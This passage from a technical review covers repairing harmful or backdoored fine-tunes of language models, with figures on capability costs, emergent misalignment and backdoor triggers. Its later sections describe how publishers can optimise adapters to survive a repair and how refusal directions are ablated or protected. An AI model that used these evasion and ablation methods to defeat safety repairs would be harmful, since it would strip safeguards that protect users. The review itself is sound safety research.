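The reversal is a warning for anyone who leaves steering on while fine-tuning a model on data that still contains the harm. It does not show that steering a finished model makes it worse, since a finished model's weights no longer change. The known danger in a finished model is choosing the wrong direction, as with the insecure-code direction that backfired in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*.

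### What suppression is worth

Advocates can reply that a repair can be useful without being permanent. Cutting harmful answers from 20% to 1% in everyday use spares many people bad advice, even if a determined user could bring the behaviour back. That user could download an uncensored model anyway. Dubiński and colleagues themselves say the interventions they tested may still be beneficial, since these often reduce misalignment even when the cue is present.

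For a specialised model, though, the cue may be part of everyday use. Nearly every question hospital staff ask a medical adapter has a medical context, which is the cue that raised misalignment to 58.2% in Mai and Kaczér's experiment. The hospital would learn very little from a low misalignment rate on general questions. The reply works better for a model whose cue is rare in practice, such as an odd output format in a general chatbot.

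The advocates have better evidence for backdoors. TBAR and NEEDLE were both tested with the trigger present, and *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) likewise measures its repair of poisoned models by attack success. These tests include the trigger, a cue that a standard test of emergent misalignment leaves out. But they don't cover a second trigger that the defender hasn't found, and a low attack success rate alone doesn't rule out the backdoor returning quickly under retraining.

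### What a claim of removal should pass

Someone who claims to have removed a behaviour, and not just suppressed it, should compare the repaired model with its base on five tests:

1. Ask the standard questions with cues from the harmful training data, including its subject, its format and any known trigger. Add near misses and opposite instructions, and an unrelated cue as a control. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest cues produce activations close to those of the inoculation context, and that this predicts a cue's strength better than its wording does. Testers can use the same measure to choose which cues to try. The repaired model should misbehave no more than the base does with the same cues.
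2. Push the activations along the harmful direction. The repaired model should need at least as large a dose as the base, and a random direction should do nothing.
3. Search the repaired model for the harmful direction again, and repeat the push with whatever turns up.
4. Train both models on the same small set of harmful examples. The repaired model should not pick up the behaviour faster.
5. Train the repaired model on harmless data of the kind its users are likely to add, then repeat the cue test.

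If the base model never had safety training, the comparison model should instead be a safely trained version of the same fine-tune. For a backdoor, it should be a clean fine-tune whose training data included the trigger phrase.

The hospital's developer could run the cue test with only the adapter and a list of questions. The other tests require access to activations or further training, so a hosting platform is better placed to run them and publish the results with the repaired model. Even a model that passes all five may respond to a cue that nobody tried, so anyone who claims removal should list the cues tested.

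## What repair costs in capability

A repair can remove the harm but damage the model so much that people no longer want to use it. The model may lose general abilities, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension, or the skill people downloaded the fine-tune for. It may also start refusing harmless requests. Its style may change too, so that a medical model that wrote like a clinician now writes like a general chatbot.

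A single score can combine losses from refusals with losses from missing knowledge. On a medical exam, a model that refuses a question about drug doses scores the same as one that has lost the knowledge to answer it. A gentler repair may recover the answer if the knowledge is still there, but otherwise the model needs retraining.

### Measuring the costs separately

Arazzi and colleagues measured several of these losses in capability for NeWTral, which translates an unsafe adapter's weights into safer ones. A judge model graded answers to harmless expert questions against reference answers, before and after the repair. The table gives averages over their seven models.

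| Version of the adapter | Change in correct answers (points) | Range across models | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious network | −0.5 | −3.9 to +1.9 | 30% |
| Routed translator | −3.7 | −8.8 to 0.0 | 13% |
| Aggressive network | −23.0 | −43.3 to −1.7 | 13% |
| Trained with safety examples | −2.8 | −6.9 to +1.9 | 1.4% |

The routed translator reduces a model's skill about as much as safety examples during training do. The 0.9-point difference is too small to matter, since a single model's figure can easily be off by two or three points.

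Arazzi and colleagues attribute the aggressive network's loss to refusals of harmless questions, not to false answers. They also found that it replaced the adapters' clinical tone with that of a generic assistant. Style needs to be tested separately from accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B, the aggressive network lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, but its answers had an average similarity of only 51% to the original adapter's, compared with 84% for the cautious network. With the routed translator, models answered harmless questions about 80% of the time both before and after the repair, so they did not become more reluctant in general.

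In some fields, such as chemistry, a repaired model will unavoidably lose some capability, because the knowledge that makes an answer useful can also make it dangerous. With the cautious network, chemistry adapters still answered questions about how to synthesise dangerous substances, and the router raised refusals of harmful chemistry requests from 40% to 77%.

Moving the weights further does little for safety and tends to reduce capability. Arazzi and colleagues compared four translator designs by how far each moved an adapter, as a fraction of the distance to its safe version. Two designs moved it about a quarter of the way and kept 84% similarity to the original answers. The other two overshot, moving it 1.19 and 1.47 times the distance, and kept 51% and 46%. Across 16 combinations of model and design, distance correlated at −0.91 with retained knowledge but only −0.25 with attack success.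 The weaker correlation disappeared once they accounted for direction, so the direction of the move mattered more for safety than its distance.

"Retained knowledge" here means similarity to the original answers, which also falls when a model refuses or changes its tone. The −0.91 therefore shows that large movements change answers a great deal, but it doesn't show how much knowledge they erase.

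### Why the cost rises with λ

In plain subtraction, the scaling factor λ sets the distance. In the earlier two-weight example, λ = 1.2 removed all the harm, and any further increase only cost skill. A similar imbalance appears in real models. Let L be a model's loss on ordinary tasks, Ĥ the vector to subtract and M the Hessian of L. If training has left the model near a minimum of L, then for small changes

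$$L(\theta-\lambda\hat H)\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\,\hat H^{\top}M\hat H$$

Doubling λ roughly quadruples the damage. The harm rate cannot fall below zero, so each further increase in λ removes less harm and does more damage than the last.

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, measured this trade-off in models that match images with text. They recorded how fine-tuning changed one model's matches between images and captions, then computed a matrix that would produce the same change in another model's last layer. They subtracted λ times that matrix's effect, rather than an ordinary weight difference, and the second model became worse at the chosen task. The table shows accuracy on that task and on two general image tests, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The last column gives the CIFAR-100 points lost per point of task accuracy lost, compared with the row above.

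| λ | Removed task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Cost per point removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3% | 77.0% | 71.5% | – |
| 0.5 | 36.2% | 76.0% | 69.3% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 25.4% | 71.9% | 63.1% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 58.9% | 47.0% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 7.3% | 34.2% | 21.6% | 3.1 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 caused almost no loss on the general tests. Raising it from 2 to 4 lowered the task score by only eight more points but lowered each general test score by about 25. The early losses roughly fit the formula. The total loss on CIFAR-100 grew 5.4-fold when λ doubled from 0.5 to 1 and 3.6-fold when it doubled from 1 to 2. Park and Cho note that their method includes no information about what to preserve, and they recommend the smallest λ that removes enough of the task.

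The effect of a given subtraction strength, λ, depends on the model. At λ = 1, OpenCLIP lost 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 27.6 on the removed task, whereas EVA-CLIP lost 8.1 and 38.2. A platform that used the same λ for every model would damage some much more than others.

The measured loss of capability also depends on the choice of general test. Park and Cho tried ordinary weight subtraction only at λ = 1, using vectors from the same model. It lowered the score by 13.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on ImageNet, while their own method lowered it by 2.7 and 4.2. Either method could look less damaging than the other if a tester reported only one of these tests.

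### Robot skills that fail together

In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested subtraction in models that control a simulated robot, where one mistake can affect later steps, unlike in image classification. They trained a separate expert for each of ten skills, such as opening a drawer. They then subtracted one expert's weight difference from a model that could perform all ten, and tested the resulting model on every skill.

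In the best cases, success on the drawer skill fell to 0% while another skill stayed at 90% or 100%. Each result covers one pair of skills, with 20 attempts per skill. Of the ten skills tested, subtraction suppressed five while leaving the untargeted skills partly working. It did not suppress three, and trying to remove either of the remaining two made the robot fail at nearly everything.

Wang and colleagues then chose the best λ for each of the five suppressible skills and tested the edited models from new starting positions. The target skills failed in every attempt, but every edit also badly damaged at least one unrelated skill. On average, the other skills kept only 52% of their original success, ranging from 78% to 4% depending on the skill removed.

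For the drawer skill, lowering λ from 1 to 0.75 still suppressed the target and raised average success on three other skills from 38% to about 75%. At λ = 1.5, every skill failed. When Wang and colleagues subtracted two skills at once, with λ reduced to compensate, the skills they wanted to keep were left at 10% success. Someone who repairs a model by subtracting several harmful vectors can't assume that the total loss of capability will equal the sum of the losses from subtracting each one alone.

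Retraining sometimes preserved other capabilities better than subtraction did. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the drawer skill, the success rate on the other nine skills was 73.9%, down from 93.3% before the edit. A method that trains on examples of both the unwanted skill and the skills to keep left it at 88.3%, while gradient ascent on the unwanted skill alone reduced success on all nine to zero. Subtraction needed no data at the time of the edit, although someone had to train the expert first.

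Small errors accumulate because each movement changes what the robot sees next. If the robot gets each step right 97% of the time instead of 99%, its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake falls from 61% to 22%. Measuring one step at a time can therefore be misleading. In one comparison, an edit that ruined the robot's behaviour raised the one-step loss less than an edit that left the other skill working.

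The exact numbers should not carry over to language models. The main robot model has only about 1.4 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues removed one of ten skills it had learned together, not a harmful change added to a safe model. Image classifiers and robot controllers also have no refusals or writing style to lose. But language models that work as agents take many steps that depend on earlier ones, so a short question-and-answer test could miss the same kind of damage. The robot results are another reason not to predict the loss of capability from cosines. Four groups of robot tasks had almost the same average cosine between their vectors, yet average success on the other skills ranged from 6% to 62%.

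### Subtracting only the unique part

If a harmful vector also contains useful changes, removing those changes from the vector before subtraction should make the repair cheaper. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, look for the useful changes by comparing a toxicity vector with vectors from unrelated fine-tunes. For each weight matrix, they find the output directions that a vector changes, collect them as the columns of Uᵢ, and form the projection

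$$P_i=U_iU_i^{\top}$$

They multiply the projections together. A direction that all the fine-tunes change passes through every projection almost intact, and one that any of them leaves alone shrinks. Suppose the toxicity vector changes the first and second of three directions, and a physics fine-tune changes the first and third:

$$P_1P_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

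Only the first direction survives, so it is the shared one. Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if at least 85% of it survives. They remove the shared part from the toxicity vector and subtract the rest from the model.

The experiment used Llama-2-7B with seven other fine-tunes, including ones trained on physics and Roman history. The table gives toxicity on two benchmarks and the average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. The last row shows Model Surgery, a rival method that uses a classifier on the activations to choose which weights to edit.

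| Edit | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2–34.7 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

Subtracting only the unique part removed more toxicity and did less damage. These results are related because a vector that does less damage can be subtracted with a larger λ. Toxicity kept falling as Damirchi and colleagues increased λ, but beyond a certain point general ability fell too, as it did in the image models. General ability fell more slowly when they compared the toxicity vector with more fine-tunes.

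The gain over ordinary subtraction is large, but Model Surgery performed about as well. Damirchi and colleagues also edited the original Llama-2 rather than a harmful fine-tune with a skill to protect. Protecting a medical adapter's skill would probably require including harmless medical fine-tunes in the comparison set. The set would also have to exclude fine-tunes with the same harm, because otherwise the method would treat the harm as shared and leave it in the model.

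### What merging removes first

Merging can weaken a harmful fine-tune with less loss of capability, but it weakens some behaviours more than others. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, mixed misaligned adapters with an unrelated benign adapter in different proportions. For each misaligned adapter, they tracked both the bad medical or financial advice it was trained on and the broad emergent misalignment that came with it.

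The broad, emergent misalignment faded before the trained behaviour did. With 40% of the benign adapter mixed in, a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained to give bad medical advice kept 37% of that tendency but only 10% of its broad misalignment. The trained behaviour persisted significantly more than the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly less in none. Shrinking the misaligned adapter without mixing in another also reduced the broad misalignment first. But when the second adapter was also misaligned, the merged model kept 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment.

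Zhou and Rodolà found that an adapter stores its trained behaviour more redundantly than it stores emergent misalignment. When they kept a random 60% of the weight changes in the medical and financial adapters for Qwen, about 30% of the trained behaviour remained, but at most about 10% of the emergent misalignment did.

This is mildly encouraging for someone who wants to keep a useful skill, because a skill that the publisher trained directly might also outlast the misalignment that came with it. But the skill in this experiment was giving bad advice, so a merged model can pass a test of broad misalignment and still give dangerous answers to medical questions.

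### Prevention during training

Whoever trains a model can try to prevent the harm during fine-tuning. Nadaf did this by projecting the persona subspace out of the activations throughout training on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace left them at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1.

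A milder restriction also reduced capability. When Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along the "write core", the margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random restriction. The margin for portraying a bad character on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random restriction left it at 9.56.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, report a much better trade-off. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and reduce misalignment. They then fine-tuned with a penalty on any increase in those features. In simplified form, the training loss is

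$$L=L_{task}+\beta\sum_k\max\!\left(0,\;z_k-z_k^{base}\right)^2$$

where z_k is the activity of feature k, z_k^base is its activity in the original model on the same text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original activity is 2, a rise to 5 adds a penalty of 9β, and a fall to 1 adds nothing. For features that become less active in misaligned models, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

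BLOCK-EM's strongest settings reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, averaged over six kinds of harmful training data. At a setting that reduced it by 93%, the model's success at the trained task fell by 4.1% in relative terms, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The penalty used features from a model trained on bad financial advice, but it also worked for the other kinds of data. In the same tests, BLOCK-EM kept more of the trained behaviour for a given reduction in misalignment than inoculation prompting, steering, or a penalty on changes to the model's outputs.

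As with λ, larger values of β did more damage. In the main financial experiment, β = 1,000 cut misalignment from 40% to 21% with little loss of coherence. β = 100,000 cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Misalignment gradually returned after more passes through the data, apparently through features outside the original 20. Nadaf reports no such return after a second pass with the projection in place.

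None of this helps a hospital that downloads a finished adapter. A fine-tuning service could use either method if adding safety examples to the training data isn't enough.

### Why the two results differ

Both studies trained models to give bad advice. Preserving that behavior shows that a method is selective, but a model that gives bad advice only about medicine is still harmful. Neither study shows how much capability a model would lose if prevention were applied to a fine-tune that teaches both a useful skill and a harmful one.

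Part of the gap probably comes from differences in measurement. Nadaf used the same alignment ratings to score both the narrow behaviour and misalignment, so anything that made all answers look better aligned would lower both scores. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured the narrow behaviour separately, by checking whether the model gave the incorrect advice in its training data.

The methods also remove different amounts of the activation along a harmful direction. If that activation is normally 2, projection sets it to 0, while BLOCK-EM penalises only a rise above 2. Nadaf's subspace came from the contrast between reckless and careful speakers, and recklessness may be what a model needs to learn bad advice. The collapse in the narrow behaviour could then be part of the repair rather than damage to useful skills. Nadaf did not test the projected model's general ability, so we can't tell from the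 published results.

Researchers could compare BLOCK-EM and projection directly by training the same model with each method on a mixture of correct legal answers and bad medical advice. They would adjust BLOCK-EM until it reduced broad misalignment as much as projection did. They would then grade the legal answers against a reference, check the medical answers for factual errors without using alignment ratings, and test general ability, refusals of harmless requests and the portrayal of villains in fiction.

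If the projected model still gave false medical advice, Nadaf's score of zero would mostly reflect how it was measured. If the false advice disappeared and the legal skill survived, projection would be the better defence, because BLOCK-EM is designed to leave the trained behaviour alone. If the legal skill or the fiction also suffered, projection would be removing something the model needs for harmless work. Training for several more passes would show whether BLOCK-EM's capability loss stays smaller only as long as its protection lasts.

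## Can a fine-tune be trained to resist repair?

Researchers rarely test repairs against publishers who adapt to them, partly because each repair requires finding a new way around it. Skipping these tests is also fair for models that were already online before the repair existed. Bach and colleagues, for example, tested their method by starting the model's answers with words that discourage refusal and by disturbing the repaired weights. Both tests cover problems that arise after the repair rather than a publisher who prepared for it.

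Publishers of fine-tunes can prepare for a repair once it is public. Arazzi and colleagues designed NeWTral as a download, so a publisher can check how an adapter behaves after repair before releasing it, while the repair stays the same. Lee and colleagues point to a precedent in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. Defences against them looked sound until attackers learned how the defences worked.

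### Two direct tests

Arazzi and colleagues tested NeWTral against a publisher who has a copy of it. They optimised one adapter so that its harmful behaviour would survive NeWTral's translation, then repaired the adapter as a hosting platform would.

| Adapter | Harmful questions answered |
|---|---|
| Before repair | 82.5% |
| Repaired | 2.5% |
| Optimised against NeWTral, then repaired | 85.0% |

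The optimisation cancelled the entire benefit of the repair without cancelling the whole weight change. In a related measurement on parts of six adapters, it removed only 48.9% of the correction that NeWTral would have made. The 85.0% comes from a single adapter, so it shows that evasion is possible but not how often it would succeed.

The evasion also left a visible mark. Let W_u be the original unsafe adapter, W_adv the version optimised against the repair, and T(W_u) the result of repairing the original. The following cosine compares the publisher's change with the correction that NeWTral would have applied:

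$$\cos\left(W_{adv}-W_u,\;T(W_u)-W_u\right)$$

The cosine between the publisher's change and the correction averaged −0.78 for the optimised adapters and never rose above −0.64 in the 28 pairs of matrices tested, so the change largely opposed the correction. When the researchers instead retrained the adapters with safety data, the cosine averaged +0.53 and never fell below +0.18.

Arazzi and colleagues report this as a property of the attack, not as a defence, and they built no detector. A platform would struggle to build one from this formula because it requires W_u, which a publisher has no reason to upload. The comparison group also makes the gap look wide. NeWTral learned from pairs of unsafe and safety-trained adapters, so safety training moves an adapter in the same direction NeWTral would. An ordinary update, such as training a medical adapter on newer medical data, might give a cosine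 near zero or slightly below it, and a detector would have to distinguish such updates from evasions.

In the other direct test, Lee and colleagues tested their repair, which removes the two largest directions from the weight difference and had restored most refusals on four models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful examples in a way designed to defeat the repair. After the repair, the model refused none of the harmful requests in any of three runs, and a classifier labeled 94% to 98% of its answers unsafe. The same repair brought refusals back to between 26% and 66% after ordinary harmful training of moderate length.

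An attacker who knows the repair method can't always evade it. A different attempt at evasion failed, and the repair brought refusals back to 72% and 94% in the two runs where the harmful training had worked. Both attempts did neutralise a filter modelled on Safe LoRA. This filter restored more refusals than shrinking the weight change by a matching amount when applied to ordinary harmful fine-tunes, but it did no better than shrinking on the two adaptive fine-tunes.

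Lee and colleagues also built a detector that scores each adapter on the shape of its weight change, and calibrated it on 75 harmless adapters for the same model. The successful evasion scored 0.973, while the harmless adapters scored at most 0.554. Attempts to make the evasion less conspicuous lowered its score only to 0.804. But with the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless adapters, the detector caught only 3 of 14 cases in which the repair had failed. Ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary harmful fine-tunes, not designed to resist repair. The detector can expose this evasion, but a low score doesn't mean that a repair has worked.

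### Training refusals to survive ablation

More evidence comes from developers who want a model to keep refusing after someone ablates its refusal direction, an attack often called abliteration. Like an adaptive publisher, they train the model to keep a behaviour through an edit they can anticipate.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). ART simulates the ablation during training and adjusts the weights so that the ablated model is worse at producing harmful text. It also trains the intact model to keep refusing.

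On Gemma3-1B, ART reduced the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%, but it also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablation success fell from 99% to 65%, but harmful fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without ART. Kuo and colleagues counted a prompt as broken if any of dozens of versions of the ablation attack worked on it, so the ablation figures are for a determined attacker.

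*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, September 2026) describes a way to mislead anyone who tries to locate a model's refusal mechanism, without changing the mechanism. The method edits a few neurons so that they add a large signal when a prompt looks harmful. This decoy signal is at right angles to the refusal direction, and it dominates the difference in average activations that an attacker measures.

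Suppose the true refusal difference is (1, 0) and the decoy adds (0, 5). The attacker measures (1, 5), which is about (0.20, 0.98) when scaled to length 1. If a later layer writes a refusal signal of (1, 0), ablating the attacker's direction gives

$$(1,\,0)-0.20\times(0.20,\,0.98)\approx(0.96,\,-0.19)$$

so 96% of the refusal signal remains.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the decoy reduced the success of standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. Against Heretic, a public tool that searches automatically for an effective ablation, success fell from 88.7% to 18.0%. Running the method takes about two minutes on a single GPU. The edited model scored 1.3 points lower on MMLU and answered 91.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 94.8%. A further edit raised that share to 99.2%.

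The protection was much weaker against an attacker who kept re-estimating the direction on the edited model. The attacker's success rate reached 65%, even against a version with several decoys. The best rival defence limited it to 58%, though all the rivals take more compute to train.

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) trains an adapter to remove the difference that the attacker measures. Training continues until activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction, while preserving the model's existing refusals and its answers to harmless prompts. If this succeeds, refusal depends on something that comparing average activations doesn't reveal.

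INSEP did much better than ART on Qwen2.5-7B. Brugere and colleagues also compared INSEP with five other defences, but not with decoys. The harm scores in the table range from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Defence | Standard ablation | Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 |

INSEP left the MMLU score almost unchanged and raised refusals of harmless requests from 5.1% to 6.4%. It ranked first on all eight models by a combined score of harm, coherence, directness, needless refusals and MMLU, although its lead on Mistral-7B was small. The combined score matters because a broken model can have a low harm score. On Llama-3.2-1B, for example, one rival defence had a harm score of 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests.

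Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against harmful fine-tuning, or against an attacker who uses optimisation to search the defended model for a better direction. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a related defence that corrupts the refusal signal at one layer and restores it at the next. With this defence, the refusal rate under Heretic's most successful attacks averaged 71.75% over four models, compared with 16.25% without it. The defence remains vulnerable mainly to attacks that estimate one direction for the whole model.

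### From protected refusals to protected harm

If developers can train refusals to survive ablation, publishers of harmful fine-tunes might be able to train harmful behaviour to survive it too. This is only an inference, because all of these defences protect refusals. The inference assumes that refusal and harmful behaviour are alike, and that the repairer can't retrain the model, compare it with its base or discard it.

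Emergent misalignment and backdoors resemble refusal in that each is something the model does, and a repairer who looks for it by comparing activations can be misled into removing the wrong direction. This applies less well to lost refusals, because the repairer adds a signal back, so a decoy has no harmful signal to hide. The publisher would have to prevent refusals from returning rather than preserve a behaviour.

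There is some evidence that misalignment can shift away from known directions without anyone intending it. During long training with BLOCK-EM's penalty on 20 features, misalignment returned even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the one they were monitoring. They searched that layer again and found other features that could steer the misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower.

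Misalignment had arisen without relying on the 20 features, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu could still remove it by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations at that single layer with the base model's at each generated token. Refusals and incoherent answers did not increase. This method is more useful for diagnosis than for repair, because it requires running both models and may also remove what the fine-tune was meant to teach.

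Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has never had the unedited model and does not fine-tune. A repairer usually has the base model, so the difference between its weights and the published model's contains anything the publisher added, including a decoy. The repairer also acts after publication and can try again if the first attempt fails, as the persistent attacker did against the decoys. But having the base model is not enough by itself, since the adaptive fine-tune that Lee and colleagues trained defeated a repair computed from the weight difference.

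The best reason to doubt that a publisher could protect a harmful fine-tune against every repair is that further training might remove the protection. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models whose refusals resisted a new attempt to ablate them, but LoRA fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations then removed most of their safety. One model's harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and another's from 0.08 to 0.91, while the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12. The protected refusals may have depended on a small weight change that further training overrode, though the paper did not test this. A protected harmful fine-tune might be equally fragile, but harmless data will not necessarily remove harm as easily as it removed these refusals.

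Some defences aim to survive retraining. TAR, for example, simulates harmful fine-tuning while training the model to stay safe. In tests by Kuo and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reduced the success of harmful fine-tuning from 76.6% to 50.4%. But in another of their experiments, TAR lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. A similar drop would make a publisher's model much less attractive.

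Resistance to one method also doesn't carry over reliably to another. SEAM is a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. It cut the success rate of plain harmful requests to 2%, but ablation raised it to 73%. If harmful behaviour works the same way, retraining could still repair a fine-tune that resists subtraction. Pawlak and colleagues showed in image models that attackers can make backdoors more likely to survive merging.

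A user can always discard a fine-tune and return to the base model, so resistance to repair is most dangerous when the user can't tell that the repair has failed. The adapter optimised against NeWTral would be easy to catch, since the model still answers 85% of harmful questions after the repair and asking a few dozen would reveal the failure. A model with a hidden trigger could pass the same test if it answers harmful questions only when the trigger is present.

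### What a hosting platform could do

The simplest precaution is to retest every model after a repair. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends retesting after any fine-tuning or adapter update, using a stable set of prompts that covers safety, privacy, jailbreaks and useful tasks. It adds that there is no reliable way to certify that a model remains safe after merging, quantization or further fine-tuning. Platforms may also face more pressure to act. Muhamed and colleagues cite draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that gives model-hosting platforms responsibilities for monitoring and mitigating misuse.

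A platform could keep its repair private so publishers can't train against it. This is untested, and the repair might not stay private. If the platform offers a corrected version beside the original, anyone can subtract one from the other to see what the repair changed. A fine-tuning service that never releases the weights could keep the repair private longer, but outside researchers couldn't check how well it works.

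Combining repairs is also untested against a publisher who expects it. The SEAM result is a reason for optimism, since protection against one kind of change failed against another. But each repair can remove some of the model's skill. When Lee and colleagues repaired adapters trained on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data, they removed only as many directions as they needed to restore refusals. The adapters still lost, on average, 72% of their improvement in matching reference answers, although they kept nearly all of their improvement in predicting the task's text. Choosing one repair at random from several would avoid adding these losses together and still make it harder for the publisher to prepare, but this is also untested.

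More evidence supports checks on weight differences. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes PEFTGuard, a classifier that detects backdoored adapters from their weights alone with near-perfect accuracy across tasks. WeightWatch also starts from the weight difference, but flags unusual activations as the model runs. These checks have to work on a very large number of uploads, and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 500 of every 10,000 harmless adapters. Lee and colleagues calibrated on harmless adapters from a single source of instruction data, so the rate could be higher on a real platform.

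Platforms could also require provenance, meaning a record of the base model, the training data and the versions saved during training. An accurate record would include the earlier adapter that the NeWTral comparison needs. Publishers could falsify the record, so the platform would have to repeat at least some of the training to check it. Provenance is untested as a protection against resistant fine-tunes.

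A fine-tuning service has the true record because it does the training itself. It can also limit which layers a customer's data may change, but the freezing experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that this protects only against small amounts of harmful data.

### An evaluation that would settle the question

He and colleagues judge a repair by how much bad behaviour it removes at once, how much returns after further training, and how much general ability the model keeps. An evaluation of resistance should add a team that plays the publisher and has full access to the repair. Let h₀ be the harm rate before repair, h_ord the rate after repairing an ordinary harmful fine-tune, and h_adp the rate after repairing one trained to resist. If the ordinary repair works, an evasion score is

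$$E=\frac{h_{adp}-h_{ord}}{h_0-h_{ord}}$$

A score of 0 means the publisher gained nothing, and a score of 1 means the publisher cancelled the repair. The NeWTral adapter scores (85.0 − 2.5)/(82.5 − 2.5), or about 1.03.

The evaluation should cover lost refusals, emergent misalignment and backdoors separately, with several base models and several runs of each. The publishing team should also have to preserve a useful skill, because few people would use a resistant model without one. The researchers would then test every resistant fine-tune against the known repair, a repair the publishing team had never seen, and brief retraining. They would also test whether a detector calibrated in advance on harmless adapters from many publishers could flag the fine-tunes.

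Lee and colleagues also recommend that researchers vary the amount of harmful training and report where the repair starts to fail. They recommend counting refusals of harmless requests and comparing the repair with a simple control, such as shrinking the weight change by the same amount. Researchers can publish all of these results without releasing the resistant models, just as Lee and colleagues published theirs without releasing the models they had damaged.

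If evasion scores were high against the known repair but low against the unseen one, platforms would do better to rotate or combine repairs. If scores were high against both but low after retraining, platforms should retrain suspicious models instead of subtracting directions from them. If resistant fine-tunes withstood all three and kept their skill, platforms would have to rely on detecting and rejecting them.
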